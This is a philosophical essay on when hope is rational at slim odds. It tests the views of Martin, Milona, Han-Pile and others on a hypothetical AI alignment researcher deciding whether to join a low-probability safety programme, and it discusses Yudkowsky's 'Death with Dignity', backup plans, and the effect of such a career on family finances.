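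The encyclopedia lists Katie Stockdale's 2021 work on the same side. In *Finding Hope*, Milona reads her 2017 paper as holding that hoping for something extremely unlikely is irrational for that reason alone. Stockdale connects this with bitterness, which she defines as anger that has, to some degree, lost hope. If people who suffer racial injustice are justified in being bitter, as she thinks they are, they must also be justified in losing some hope that others will treat them justly.

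Milona agrees that the bitterness is justified but thinks it may be pessimistic without being hopeless. A bitter person can keep hoping for improvement while expecting none, which would explain why some bitter people still argue with those who have wronged them. He also defends hoping for a racially just society even if one is extremely unlikely. Such a hope can be "patient", staying in the background for long periods and becoming active when there is something to do. It helps a person notice opportunities and can lead to hopes for nearer things, such as fairer voting rules. Someone with this hope can still be deeply sad about the odds.

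This is a good reply to anyone who would rule out a hope by its probability alone. It also casts doubt on the Merkel example, which is odd partly because it is hard to see why anyone would want the outcome. If the hoper has a reason to want it and only smiles at the thought, her hope seems eccentric and harmless. Moellendorf's own approach supports this conclusion. If the minimum probability is lower when the hoper loses less by hoping, a very small chance should be enough when she loses almost nothing.

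His view is then close to Martin's, since both make the chance a person needs depend on what she will do with it. For example, a plan that costs *K* whether or not it succeeds, and brings a benefit of *V* if it does, has a positive expected value only if its chance of success is greater than *K*/*V*. Action A therefore needs a chance above 20/100, or 20%, to have a positive expected value, and above 32% to do better than Action B.

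When the goal is the survival of humanity, *V* is so large that the minimum chance, *K*/*V*, may be tiny. If survival is worth a million times what the researcher gives up, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify her work. Many unpromising programmes could claim that chance, so the minimum rules out very little. She learns more by comparing the programme with whatever else she could do with the ten years, including other work on the same problem. The comparison should also use the amount by which her effort would raise the chance of success, which may be much smaller than her 2%.

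Moellendorf also asks who bears the burden of proof. A conservative rule would presume that a chance is too small for hope until someone shows otherwise, while a permissive rule would presume that it is large enough. The harm done by misplaced hope favours the conservative rule. He describes a dying person who fantasises about recovery when she should be planning her estate, and an activist who turns down modest reforms for a sweeping change that will probably never come. But he sides with the permissive rule because hope eases anxiety and supports collective effort. On his view, nobody needs to establish the odds before hoping that a sitting president loses an election.

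That conclusion fits the election example better than the activist example. The relief from anxiety comes mostly from feeling hopeful, whereas the losses in his examples come from what people do or fail to do. Letting the burden of proof change with the activity would be more consistent with his concern about losses. The researcher can feel hopeful about humanity's survival without proving anything to her colleague, but he can fairly ask for her evidence if she means to spend ten years on one programme.

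### Whether anyone needs the licensing stance

Milona thinks we can explain the difference between Bess and Chris by their desires and beliefs, without supposing that Bess has a licensing stance that Chris lacks. He starts from the fact that a belief can change the character of a desire. For example, Cynthia is at a restaurant and wants a slice of pie, which she takes for granted she will order after her meal. When she hears that the kitchen often runs out by this time of the evening, she starts to hope for the pie and immediately looks for the waiter.

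Milona calls the beliefs and other mental states that directly influence a desire its cognitive base. On his revised standard theory, a person hopes for an outcome if and only if she believes it has a probability between 0 and 1 and desires it, with that belief in the desire's cognitive base. In despair, the belief and the desire may both remain, but the belief no longer influences the desire, which has become a mere wish. A football fan in this state may admit that her team could win, yet feel so sure it won't that she can't bring herself to watch.

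Milona then reconsiders the stipulation that Alan and Bess want the cure equally. A desire's strength can lie in how far it moves a person to act, how much of her attention it takes up, and how intensely she feels it. If their desires are equal in every respect, Bess's desire can't have moved her to enrol any more than Alan's moved him. Milona says the case then no longer counts against the standard account. Alan hopes just as Bess does but has a different attitude to his hope. Alternatively, his desire may respond to a belief that he won't be cured, while hers responds to the belief that she might be.

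The second explanation fits Martin's case less well than Milona implies. If Alan's desire responds only to the belief that he won't be cured, then on Milona's theory he doesn't hope at all, but Martin described a man who hopes a little. Milona does show that much of the difference between the patients can be described without mentioning permission. His theory is less useful for the researcher's decision, because her 2% may be in the cognitive base of a powerful desire that draws her into a programme she has no good reason to join. When Milona considers whether people should hope for racial justice, he appeals to the good that hope does in their lives, which is the kind of reason Martin's norm requires. So although he has removed the licensing stance from the definition of hope, he still has to judge whether a hope is worth having.

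Sherman asks why rational endorsement should be part of hope. Including it forces Martin to deny full hope to small children and to the dog waiting under the dinner table. Sherman suggests that it might be enough to add that a hopeful person feels more cheered than dismayed when she thinks about the uncertain outcome. That condition would include the dog, but it may exclude some people in great distress. Han-Pile describes someone in a hospital waiting room while a loved one has a life-and-death operation with a very low chance of success. The person waiting may be far more frightened than cheered and still be hoping with all her strength.

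It is also hard to say what kind of mental state the licensing stance would be. Philosophers often divide mental states into those that aim to fit the world, as beliefs do, and those that move people to make the world fit them, as desires do. Martin says the stance does neither. Fredericks sees a tension, because Martin doubts these categories here but relies on them elsewhere. Martin has to sort mental states into types to say which norms apply to each. If the sorting is unreliable, so is her claim that only practical norms apply to the stance.

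Han-Pile doubts that people can take the stance for practical reasons. Martin compares taking it to learning to see an abstract painting as a landscape, which a viewer might do for a reward. Han-Pile replies that the shapes in such a painting are indefinite enough to allow this, but that no sum of money would enable a viewer to see a duck-rabbit as a lamp post. Someone may rationally want to see a slim chance in a hopeful light and still be unable to. The viewer of the painting also has nothing vital at stake, whereas a patient facing death may be too anxious to change how the odds look to her.

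Martin's description of the patient's reasoning doesn't help distinguish the patient from Pettit's Bess. In a passage that Han-Pile quotes, the patient fears that bad odds will paralyse her and decides "I'd best not think about how poor the odds are". This is very close to putting the odds out of her mind, which Martin criticises Pettit for having Bess do. Martin needs the distinction, and the best way to preserve it is probably to say that the patient dwells on the possibility of a cure but never plans as though a cure were likely.

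Han-Pile adds a dilemma. If Bess knows that she treats her desire as a reason only because doing so benefits her, she will suspect that it isn't a genuine reason and lose hope. If she doesn't know this, she is deceiving herself. But it seems she could know this and still hope. People put on cheerful music to improve their mood, knowing why they do it, and it often works. Bess would have grounds for suspicion if she were using the benefits of hope as evidence that the drug will work, but the licensing stance doesn't change her credence.

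The objection is stronger for feelings than for plans. Han-Pile quotes Gabriel Segal and Mark Textor, who point out that you might be unable to hope that an asteroid will miss the Earth even if someone offered you a million pounds to do so. She also notes that people have more control over their plans than over their thoughts and feelings, and that Martin tends to treat these alike. The waiting room example illustrates this difference, though Han-Pile uses it mainly against Pettit. It would be jarring for the woman to set the odds aside and make plans for success. Han-Pile thinks such a person accepts how little she can do and stays open to what may come, without choosing to do either.

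By the researcher's figures, her programme contributes nothing in most of the futures where humanity survives, and she can only watch what other people do. She may or may not feel hopeful about those futures, and deliberation may do little to change that. But she can decide whether to stay in the programme for ten years.

Martin may have meant the licensing stance as a reconstruction of how people could justify their hopes, not as a description of what goes on in their minds. Han-Pile objects to this reading too. If the reconstruction is available to a person while she hopes, it makes hoping too intellectual. If it becomes available only afterwards, nothing guarantees that it played any part in her hoping, and thinking about it may change how she remembers the experience.

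If Han-Pile is right, Martin loses her explanation of why Bess hopes more strongly than Alan but keeps her account of how to defend a hope. In that account, evidence supports the credence, the desire supplies the reason to act, and the person's other ends determine whether the chance is good enough for a particular activity. Han-Pile's objection does little to weaken this account when nobody has carried out the plan yet, because there is no past state of mind to misdescribe. The researcher could work through the defence, conclude that a 2% chance justifies her ten years, and start work without feeling hopeful.

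## Choosing which plans, feelings and imaginings the chance permits

The chance a person needs depends on the activity, so the researcher has to judge whether her 2% is high enough for each one. Bess shouldn't spend her savings on a house to live in after her recovery, but she may imagine her granddaughter's wedding and do the exercises that would help her return to work.

The exercises and the house are both plans, so Bess can't tell them apart by saying that daydreams are safe and plans are not. The exercises take half an hour a day and probably do her some good even if the drug fails, while the house is worth the money only if she lives.

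### Planning for success and planning on it

A person plans *for* an outcome when she acts to bring it about, or to be ready for it, without assuming it will happen. She plans *on* it when she treats it as settled when making other decisions. A couple who choose a garden for their wedding are planning for sunshine, and if they also decide not to hire a tent, they are planning on sunshine.

Planning on an outcome is often sensible. People plan on their trains running and their employers paying them, and they could hardly get through a month otherwise. Suppose a tent would cost a couple £500, and rain without one would do £5,000 of damage. They save money on average by going without the tent if the chance of rain is below 10%.

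At a 2% chance of success, failure is forty-nine times as likely as success. Planning on success is therefore worthwhile, on average, only if the loss from being wrong is less than one forty-ninth of the gain from being right. However valuable success itself would be, even if it meant humanity's survival, the relevant gain is only what a person gets by planning on success instead of merely planning for it. Bess would get the same cure whether or not she had bought the house, so buying it early only lets her move in sooner. If the researcher stops paying into her pension because she assumes that well-aligned AI will provide for everyone, she gets a slightly higher income now and risks her financial security in old age, without raising humanity's chance of survival.

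She could make the opposite mistake and plan on failure. If she is 90% confident of catastrophe, she might empty her pension because she expects nobody to be alive to draw one. That leaves a 10% chance that she grows old without money, and she admits she could be persuaded the chance is as high as 40%.

Martin's analysis explains why hopeful planning usually includes a backup plan. Bess's hope doesn't change her odds, so she has as much reason to write a will as a patient with the same odds who has no hope. Writing one doesn't make her hope half-hearted, since she can sign it in the morning and spend the afternoon on her exercises.

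### How a hope shapes intentions

Some backup plans conflict with the hope. In *Hoping and Intending*, Mason (2021) imagines that she has bought a ticket home for a time before the final round of a competition and can't afford another. If she then said she hoped to win, she would sound insincere or confused. The claim wouldn't seem odd if she could exchange the ticket.

Mason explains cases like this by building intention into hope. On her account, hoping for an outcome means valuing it, regarding it as uncertain, and therefore shaping one's intentions around it. She takes her notion of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as plans that control what people do and that people don't reconsider every time they learn something new.

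A hoped-for outcome can shape intentions in several ways. It may be the end a person pursues, as when campaigners march to change a law. It may be a condition in her plans, as when she intends to picnic if the weather is good. It may also be a constraint, ruling out some actions or giving a point to others that would otherwise lack one. Mason illustrates this with Viktor Frankl's memoir of the Nazi concentration camps. Prisoners who had given up hope smoked their last cigarettes instead of keeping them to trade for food. Another prisoner had seen no reason to go on living until Frankl reminded him that he might see his child again.

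The researcher's hope could appear in her plans in all these ways. One of her ends is to make her method work. She has a conditional plan to spend a year helping AI companies install it if it works. She won't sign a contract that forbids her to publish safety results, because the ban might prevent anyone from using what she finds.

Mason thinks that hopes, like intentions, must be consistent with one another, because people can't carry out intentions that conflict. It would be irrational to hope for a picnic tomorrow afternoon and also hope to be in the cinema then. A job applicant can hope to get each of two jobs as long as her plans for each are conditional on getting it, which they aren't if she has signed a lease in both cities.

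The researcher can test her backup plan the same way. She can keep her programming skills up to date in case the programme closes while still trying to make it succeed. Accepting a job elsewhere that starts a month before the decisive experiment is more like buying the early ticket home.

Mason goes further and denies that a person hopes for an outcome if she could influence it but has no motivation to do so. *Imaginative Hope* (2024) objects that this makes it impossible to describe complacent hope, which worries political activists. The climate group Extinction Rebellion's slogan is "hope dies, action begins" because the group thinks hopeful people leave the problem to politicians and inventors. Some people surely hope this way about AI. A man might badly want somebody to avert catastrophe, save for his old age in case somebody does, and do nothing to help. Mason's definition seems to allow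 that he hopes, since the outcome shapes his intentions about money. Her consistency requirement is useful whether or not she is right to exclude people who don't help.

According to *Imaginative Hope*, Cheshire Calhoun focuses more on what keeps people going than on whether their plans fit together. Calhoun distinguishes a person's aims and plans for the future from the idea of the future that she lives under. The person works out what may happen and prepares for it, but she also projects herself into one version of the future, which includes success if she is hopeful. Calhoun calls this a "phenomenological idea" of the future, meaning how the future appears to the person from the inside. Calhoun thinks such hope can sustain people's projects in difficult circumstances.

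Even at a 2% chance, a person can live under an idea of the future that includes success without planning on it. A doctoral student may get through a dull month in the archives by thinking of herself as a future historian, while knowing that most people with her degree end up in other work. This does her no harm as long as she also applies for other jobs. But if she turns down a good offer because she thinks historians don't do that kind of work, she is basing the decision on her imagined future when she should base it on the odds.

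Hope may not require such a picture. *Imaginative Hope* takes from Palmqvist the case of a terminally ill patient whose experience has made her gloomy. When she thinks about the future, she sees herself dying, yet she retains some hope of recovery. An alignment researcher could likewise picture failure whenever she looks ahead and still design each experiment to give the programme its best chance. If her plans are sound, she doesn't need a cheerful picture, although without one she may find it harder to carry on for ten years.

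### What imagining success can do

According to Stonestreet, Martin thinks a hopeful fantasy can affect a person's agency if the person imagines herself doing something in it. The fantasy may make her feel more capable, and so influence which ends she chooses and how she pursues them. She may also notice details she had missed, which can make her more or less dedicated to the outcome. Because a hopeful person considers her fantasies justified, they tend to last, which gives them more time to have these effects.

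*Hopes and Dreams* makes the related claim that fantasies can give people reasons to modify their goals and projects. Suppose the researcher imagines the meeting at which an AI company agrees to use her method. In her daydream, an engineer asks how much it will slow the system down, and she realises that she doesn't know, which gives her a reason to find out. She might also notice that her daydreams about success are mostly about the prize she'd win, which would be a reason to re-examine why she chose this programme.

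Imagination may matter more for a large collective goal than for a private one. *Imaginative Hope* argues that people working towards such goals can lose heart because of the gap between their own efforts and a result they may not live to see. Picturing the result, or a way of reaching it, can make the gap feel smaller. The article describes a legal scholar's visit to Kyiv in the autumn of 2022. The war was still going badly in places, but the politicians and activists he met preferred to talk about reconstruction, constitutional reform and joining the European Union. They could discuss these plans without assuming that Ukraine would win, and the country would need them if it did.

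The same article borrows an example about means from Jack Kwong. Margaret is about to abandon a research paper when she hears a lecture on a new concept and sees how to use it in her argument. She regains hope and eagerly returns to work. She already knew what a finished paper would look like but had been unable to picture how to get there. But finishing the paper is largely up to her, as *Imaginative Hope* points out. The alignment researcher can picture every step of her own work and still depend on companies and governments to do the rest.

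Martin also warns about fantasy, and Milona explains the warning with her example of a high school student who hopes to get into a certain college. Imagining life in the dorms reminds the student why she wants to go, and imagining writing a good personal statement may give her ideas for it. But she can become so absorbed in imagining the dorms that she never writes the statement. Martin thinks the self-help writer Wallace Wattles encouraged this by telling readers to picture the things they wanted as already theirs and to banish all doubt. In her view, fantasies about only the outcome may fail to motivate people or even demotivate them, and fantasies that nobody checks against reality can produce motivation that ignores the odds.

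Milona replies that Wattles's real mistake was believing that imagining possessions would draw them towards him, so he used imagining as a means, though a useless one. Milona then argues that hope itself keeps fantasies realistic, because a hopeful desire responds to the hoper's belief about what is possible. If the student hopes to attend a decent college but thinks the Ivy League is beyond her, her hope should lead her to picture the state university. She may still daydream about Harvard, but Milona calls that a playful fantasy, like a *Star Trek* fan's daydreams about exploring space. He thinks hope's real danger is wishful thinking. Because hope connects the desire so closely to the estimate of the chance, the desire may push the estimate up. He presents this as a hypothesis and says he knows of no data either way.

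This reply deals with fantasies about outcomes that the person thinks are out of reach, but Martin's worry also covers outcomes within reach. If the researcher spends every afternoon picturing her programme's success, her fantasy is about the outcome she hopes for and involves no mistake about its probability. It counts as hopeful on Milona's account, but she still hasn't done any work. Learning that some of her daydreams were playful wouldn't help her much, because she would have lost those afternoons too.

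### Experiments on fantasies and backup plans

Psychologists have tested part of Martin's warning. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) distinguished expecting success from enjoying fantasies about it. They studied graduates looking for work, students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients having a hip replaced. People who expected to succeed tended to do better, but those with more positive fantasies tended to do worse. Two years later, the job seekers with more positive fantasies had sent fewer applications and received fewer offers.

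Those studies measured fantasies that people already had, so something else about the daydreamers might explain the results. In *Positive Fantasies About Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, Heather Kappes and Oettingen (2011) instead asked participants to imagine the future. Those asked to imagine an ideal future showed less energy afterwards, measured partly by physiological tests, than those who imagined it in a more questioning or neutral way. This supports Martin's claim that dwelling on the outcome alone can reduce motivation.

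The result about expectations doesn't justify the researcher in expecting more. Job seekers who expect offers may do so because they are well qualified, and raising her credence above what the evidence supports wouldn't make her programme any better. Those studies also give her little reason to stop imagining the steps of her work, because they concerned idealised fantasies.

Backup plans may also have a drawback. In *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit* (2016), Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman had people unscramble sentences to earn a reward such as a free snack. Those who first thought of other ways to get free food in case they didn't do well enough did worse on the task. The experiments suggested that having an alternative made them want the reward less.

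The experiments used a short task with a snack as the reward, which is very different from ten years of research, and the backup plan offered much the same good as the original goal. The researcher has no other way to get humanity's survival if everyone's efforts fail, so a pension is unlikely to make her want it less. A backup career might make her care less about her programme, which could be a loss if she worked less hard, or a benefit if it helped her admit that the programme wasn't working. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger over a decade. A reasonable compromise is to make the backup plan early, put it away, and look at it again on a fixed date, so that she has the protection without thinking about failure every morning.

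### Two ways of planning for AI catastrophe

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post announcing MIRI's new strategy, "Death with Dignity". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should maximise the log odds of its survival, and that the way to do this is to think of the task as dying with dignity. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, Ladish takes most of it seriously because Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days.

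The odds of an outcome are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log odds}=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Doubling the odds always adds one to their base-2 logarithm, and Yudkowsky calls this gain a bit of dignity. The alignment researcher gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a discovery doubles the odds to 2 to 9, the chance rises to 2/11, or about 18.2%.

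| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |

Someone who starts at 0.01% and rounds to whole numbers will see her chance go from 0% to 0% even if she makes progress, as Yudkowsky himself puts it. Few people can stay motivated by that. Counting in bits lets them see their progress. It also helps people with different forecasts talk to one another, since they might agree that a result doubles the odds while disagreeing about what the odds were.

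The measure is less useful for deciding how much to sacrifice. A bit adds 16.7 percentage points to a 50% chance but almost nothing to a 0.01% chance. Yudkowsky seems to accept this in practice. He writes that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance seemed nearer to 50%, and that he now tries a little less hard. If only bits mattered, the lower odds would have given him no reason to slow down.

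The researcher could also be misled if she averaged bits across different possible results. Suppose that one project would certainly raise humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 18.2%. A riskier one is equally likely to raise it to 40% or lower it to 1%, which makes the overall chance 20.5%. The risky project is better for survival, but it loses about 0.4 bits on average, because the fall to 1% loses more bits than the rise to 40% gains. To avoid this mistake, she should work out the overall chance under each project before converting it into log odds.

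Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions matters more for planning. Someone devises a scheme that would work only if some unlikely thing were true, and tells herself that she may as well assume it, since otherwise everyone dies anyway. Then she meets another obstacle and does the same. Suppose the researcher's method needs a year of testing, so she assumes that companies will pause for a year, to which she gives a 10% chance. She next assumes that every major government will enforce the pause (20%, if the companies agree) and that nobody will cheat (50%, if governments enforce it). Her plan now depends on three assumptions that together have a 1% chance of being true. A cruder test that took a month might have done some good in the other 99% of cases, but she never developed one.

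In the terms used here, she has planned on the pause when she should only have planned for it. She could design the full test in case there is a pause and still ask what she could do in a month. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something unexpectedly went right and people were in a position to use it. He doubts that many of them will have spent the previous years preparing for one particular miracle.

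Ladish agrees with the strategy but dislikes the name. To him, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he finds it depressing. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly plays to her outs by working out which cards could still win her the game and playing so that she can use them if they come, rather than trying to limit the damage, which usually only delays the loss.

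Applied literally to alignment research, the card game would justify too much. Suppose the player has one turn left, and two of the 40 cards in her deck would save her. She is right to plan on this 5% chance and play as though she will draw one of them, because if she draws any other card, she loses whatever she does. But she knows what is in her deck, and losing badly is no worse for her than losing narrowly. The alignment researcher doesn't know which methods could work, and a bad plan might use up money that another programme needed or make catastrophe more likely.

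Ladish warns that the real world is much more complex than a card game and that people mustn't stake everything on one clever scheme. He says someone with no outs should spend her time looking for some, by searching for new alignment methods, finding talented researchers, or working on policies that would give everyone more time. He adds that playing to one's outs doesn't justify bad plans, and he thinks most violent or crazy plans are bad ones.

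He also distinguishes an improbability that is comfortable to assume from one that humanity needs in order to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to happen, and he thinks a person may work on one of them even if she doubts the others will happen. Suppose the researcher's 2% comes from a 20% chance that her method works and, if it does, a 10% chance that companies will use it in time to help humanity survive. She may work on the method while believing that companies will probably ignore it, but she shouldn't assume they will use it, because then she would have no reason to think about its price. If she learns that a cheaper version would be a little less reliable but much more likely to be used, she should consider building that one instead.

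Yudkowsky could accept this, since work on a necessary part of a solution can raise the odds of survival. He would also permit the other kinds of work Ladish lists. In his post, he rules out deceiving supporters about the odds to raise money, and Ladish does not excuse it in his reply. Neither would let the researcher plan on the pause. It is hard to find a plan that one would allow and the other would forbid, which supports Ladish's claim that the strategies are identical.

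They do disagree about feelings and imaginings. Yudkowsky advises people not to focus their emotions on a goal they probably won't reach, and to care instead about achieving a little more dignity. Ladish enjoys thinking about a glorious future and says that focusing his emotions on it helps him get up in the morning. On Martin's analysis, they disagree about which hopeful activities a slim chance permits, so they disagree about hope itself even if their plans are the same. Like Alan and Bess, they could both be rational, since Yudkowsky may be protecting himself from disappointment and wishful thinking, while Ladish may need to imagine a good future to keep working. The experiments on fantasies give Ladish some reason to check that his imagining does lead to work, though he presumably knows more about its effect on him than he could learn from a study of job seekers.

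*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that someone who feels paralysed by terrible odds can change her psychology, her beliefs or her goals. Changing her psychology would be best but is very hard. Changing her beliefs, which it calls "hope", means persuading herself that something she can do will make survival likely. But beliefs are connected, so one false belief soon leads to others and to bad decisions. It therefore favours Yudkowsky's solution of changing the goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival, because this should distort her decisions less.

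The warning about false beliefs is sound, but hope in Martin's sense doesn't require them, so the researcher can keep both her credence and her goal. Ladish makes a similar point when he says that hope and long odds are compatible. Changing the goal is also risky, because someone who sets out to fail with dignity may come to prefer work that looks serious over work that would help.

### What a 2% chance permits

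The researcher can now ask what she would lose from each possible activity in the 98% of cases in which humanity doesn't survive or survives without her programme's help.

| Activity | What it stakes | What would make it unreasonable at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Picturing a world in which the programme has helped | Time and attention | It takes the place of work, or success starts to seem likelier than 2% |
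| Picturing the steps that would lead there | A few hours | She never checks the steps against what companies and colleagues are doing |
| Feeling excited about an early result | Disappointment later | She stops listening to people who doubt the result |
| Working on one necessary part of a solution | Months of work and the money that pays for it | The part is useful only if several further assumptions hold, or other work would do more good |
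| Preparing for companies to use the method | A few weeks | She does it before she has any evidence that the method works |
| Keeping a backup plan | Some time and perhaps some effort | It prevents the programme from succeeding, like the early ticket home |
| Spending her retirement savings because she expects success | Her security in old age | The spending does nothing to make success more likely |
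| Telling a donor that success is likely | The donor's money and other people's trust | Her own estimate already makes it false |
| Harming other people for the sake of the programme | Their safety, and support for everyone else in the field | They suffer the harm whether or not the programme helps, and they never agreed to the risk |

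## Deciding on a career in AI safety with low credence in success

Suppose the programme has offered the researcher a job, but she hasn't joined yet. She is 34, writes software for a bank, and supports a partner and two young children on her salary. So far she has judged hopeful activities one at a time, but the job would involve most of them at once: ten years of work, a good deal of imagining, and a lower income for her family.

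Someone with her credences could accept for different reasons, as two imagined versions of her, Ines and Ruth, illustrate. Both badly want humanity to survive, and both think there is a 2% chance that it will survive with the programme's help. Ines would join mainly to leave results that other researchers can use. She hopes the programme will succeed but, like Alan, seldom mentions this when she explains her decision. Ruth would join because of the 2% chance. She admits that it is small but says that success is still possible and that this is why she is going.

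### What a failure would leave

On the researcher's figures, the other 98% consists of a 90% chance of AI catastrophe and an 8% chance that humanity survives without the programme's help. In either case, she may well learn that the programme has failed years before the outcome is settled. Perhaps its main method stops working on newer systems and the funder withdraws. She would then be 41, with children at school and rent to pay. Ines and Ruth should each ask whether their schemes of ends would still hold together at that point.

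Ines seems better placed. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that other researchers will build on her results, whatever happens to humanity. Then she has a fair chance of getting what she mainly wanted even if the programme fails. Alan had a similar advantage, but he could expect future patients to exist whether or not he recovered, whereas Ines thinks the people who use her results will probably suffer the catastrophe that the results failed to prevent.

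If she values her results only because they might help prevent a catastrophe, her 40% is little comfort, because it is the chance of completing one step toward an outcome she still puts at 2%. The 40% matters in its own right only if she also values something whose value a later catastrophe wouldn't cancel, such as understanding how these systems work or teaching students who enjoy the subject.

She can check this by asking whether she would take the job if the programme had no chance of helping humanity survive. If she would, she wants a research job, and she should compare this one with others, some of which pay better. If she wouldn't, she is more like Ruth than she thought.

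Ruth thinks the outcome she is joining for has a 1 in 50 chance of happening. Her plan would be a poor one if she would regard her ten years of work as wasted whenever it didn't happen. But she may not see failure that way, just as a lifeboat crew that searches all night and finds nobody doesn't usually regret going out. She may want there to be a serious attempt to avert catastrophe, and want to do her share of it, and she can achieve both of those ends even if the attempt fails.

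Ruth could easily say beforehand that trying will be enough, then discover in the seventh year that it wasn't. Listing what she would still have if the programme closed can help her judge. Her scheme of ends can probably survive the failure if the list includes her partner, some friends from outside the field and a trade that people will pay for, but probably not if everything on it came with the job.

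### Putting figures on the decision

Ines and Ruth have the same bills. The figures below are invented, and the money is after tax.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Years she means to commit | 10 |
| First review | After 3 years |
| Income forgone | £20,000 a year (the bank pays £60,000 and the programme £40,000) |
| Household spending | £40,000 a year |
| Savings | £30,000, which would last nine months |
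| Transferable skills | She could find another software job in three months now, but each year away adds a month |

Her rule is to stay only as long as her savings would support the family until she found other work. Her pay at the programme only just covers the family's spending, so her savings don't grow. The variable is how long she stays.

| Programme closes after | Months needed to find work | Months her savings last | Shortfall |
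|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 9 | None |
| 6 years | 9 | 9 | None |
| 7 years | 10 | 9 | About £3,300 |
| 10 years | 13 | 9 | About £13,300 |

Her answer changes between the sixth year and the seventh. On these figures, she can accept the job and plan to stay for six years, but not for ten. She could stay longer if she kept her skills up to date. Spending half a day a week, a tenth of her working time, on ordinary software work might keep the search at six months.

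This calculation does not use her 2% credence in success. If her credence were 4%, she would still think the programme 96% likely to fail, and she would need the same savings. Her exact credence matters much more when she compares the job with other ways of pursuing the same goal.

For instance, she could stay at the bank and give the programme the £20,000 a year that she would have lost by joining. If a researcher as good as she is costs the programme £80,000 a year, her gift funds a quarter of one. Joining is four times as useful as the gift if the post would otherwise stay empty. But if she displaces another applicant who would do the job 90% as well, she adds only a tenth of a researcher's work, and the gift is the better choice. The two options are equal when the other applicant is 75% as good. Her estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of the outcome depending on her work should already account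 for whoever would otherwise have had the job.

Ruth says she is joining because of the chance of success, so she ought to prefer whichever raises that chance more, joining or donating. Ines can't leave results of her own by donating. If either of them would still rather join when donating would do more, part of what she wants is to do the work herself. That is a respectable goal, and she may give it some weight, but she shouldn't count it as a benefit to humanity.

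### What the family gives up

Her children's welfare is among her own ends, so on Martin's norm she has to consider how the plan affects them as well as what it might do for the world. If catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it saves 800,000 lives on average, which can make the family's loss of £200,000 over ten years look trivial. But the same multiplication would excuse almost anything she did to her children, including things no decent parent would do.

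She can't honestly say that she is doing it for them, either. If her work lowers each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, it saves 0.0004 lives on average in a family of four. At a cost of £200,000, that is £500 million per life. Nobody thinking only of her family would buy safety at that price. The sacrifice makes sense as something she does for everyone, but her partner and children would be paying part of the cost.

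Her partner can agree to this or refuse, but the children are too young to do either, so she has to ask whether they would still have what children need. They probably would on £40,000 a year with nine months of savings, and many parents ask as much of their families by becoming musicians or priests. They probably wouldn't if she spent the savings on extra computing time for the programme.

The hope itself also has a drawback, separate from the lower salary. Moellendorf argues that adopting a hope rules out some actions, emotions and attitudes inconsistent with it. He suggests that the dying patient who fantasises about recovery might be happier if she turned to her family and friends, her garden, her books or her painting. If Ruth spends dinner working out an experiment in her head, her children lose her company for the evening.

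Her pessimism makes that loss larger. Suppose she expects catastrophe in about fifteen years. Ten years at the programme would then take up two thirds of the time she expects to have with her children. Ruth still needs savings, but extra money is less useful to someone who expects a short future, so she should probably worry more about getting home on time than about the £200,000.

### How people in the field describe such careers

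In June 2026 Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, about the psychological toll of working on existential risks, which include human extinction. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on doing good through one's career, Rodriguez says that some people in this work wonder whether to delay or forgo having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. They may believe that the stakes are enormous and also fear that they are wrong about AI and "wasting our careers".

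For the interview, Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other problems that they consider important and neglected. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The proportions reporting various difficulties were:

- 68% had trouble switching off after work,
- 60% had felt like impostors,
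- 59% had experienced some burnout,
- 56% felt guilt,
- 54% felt anxiety or worry about their work.

Greenberg says very few had what might count as a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% said psychological difficulties did at least moderate harm to their productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

These figures come from a small group that worked on several causes. People who were struggling may have been more willing to answer, while those who had already quit were presumably harder to reach. Postdoctoral researchers and junior doctors might well report similar strain, so the survey doesn't show that the long odds are to blame. But it does give the researcher reason to doubt that she will want to stay for ten years, and to lower her estimate of 1 in 10,000 if it assumed she would always be at her best.

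The interview also suggests that, unlike Ines and Ruth, few people join for a single reason. Rodriguez remembers a "high" when she first became convinced of these risks, because she had learned something important and had a chance to help with a problem that few people took seriously. She also found the ideas as interesting as good science fiction. Greenberg thinks such experiences are common, since people like to feel that they have special knowledge, and a shared cause can give them meaning and a community. Rodriguez adds that she finds it hard to rest partly because she wants people to admire how hard she works.

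Martin's analysis doesn't require anyone to get rid of these motives. Ruth may be drawn to the programme by its interesting people as well as by the 2%, and she is free to treat both as reasons. But if much of her enthusiasm comes from the excitement of special knowledge, she should expect it to decrease once everyone around her knows the same things.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from August 2026, describes how such careers begin, drawing on its author's summer residency at Constellation, a workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area that many AI safety organisations share. One resident arrived with good connections and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before.

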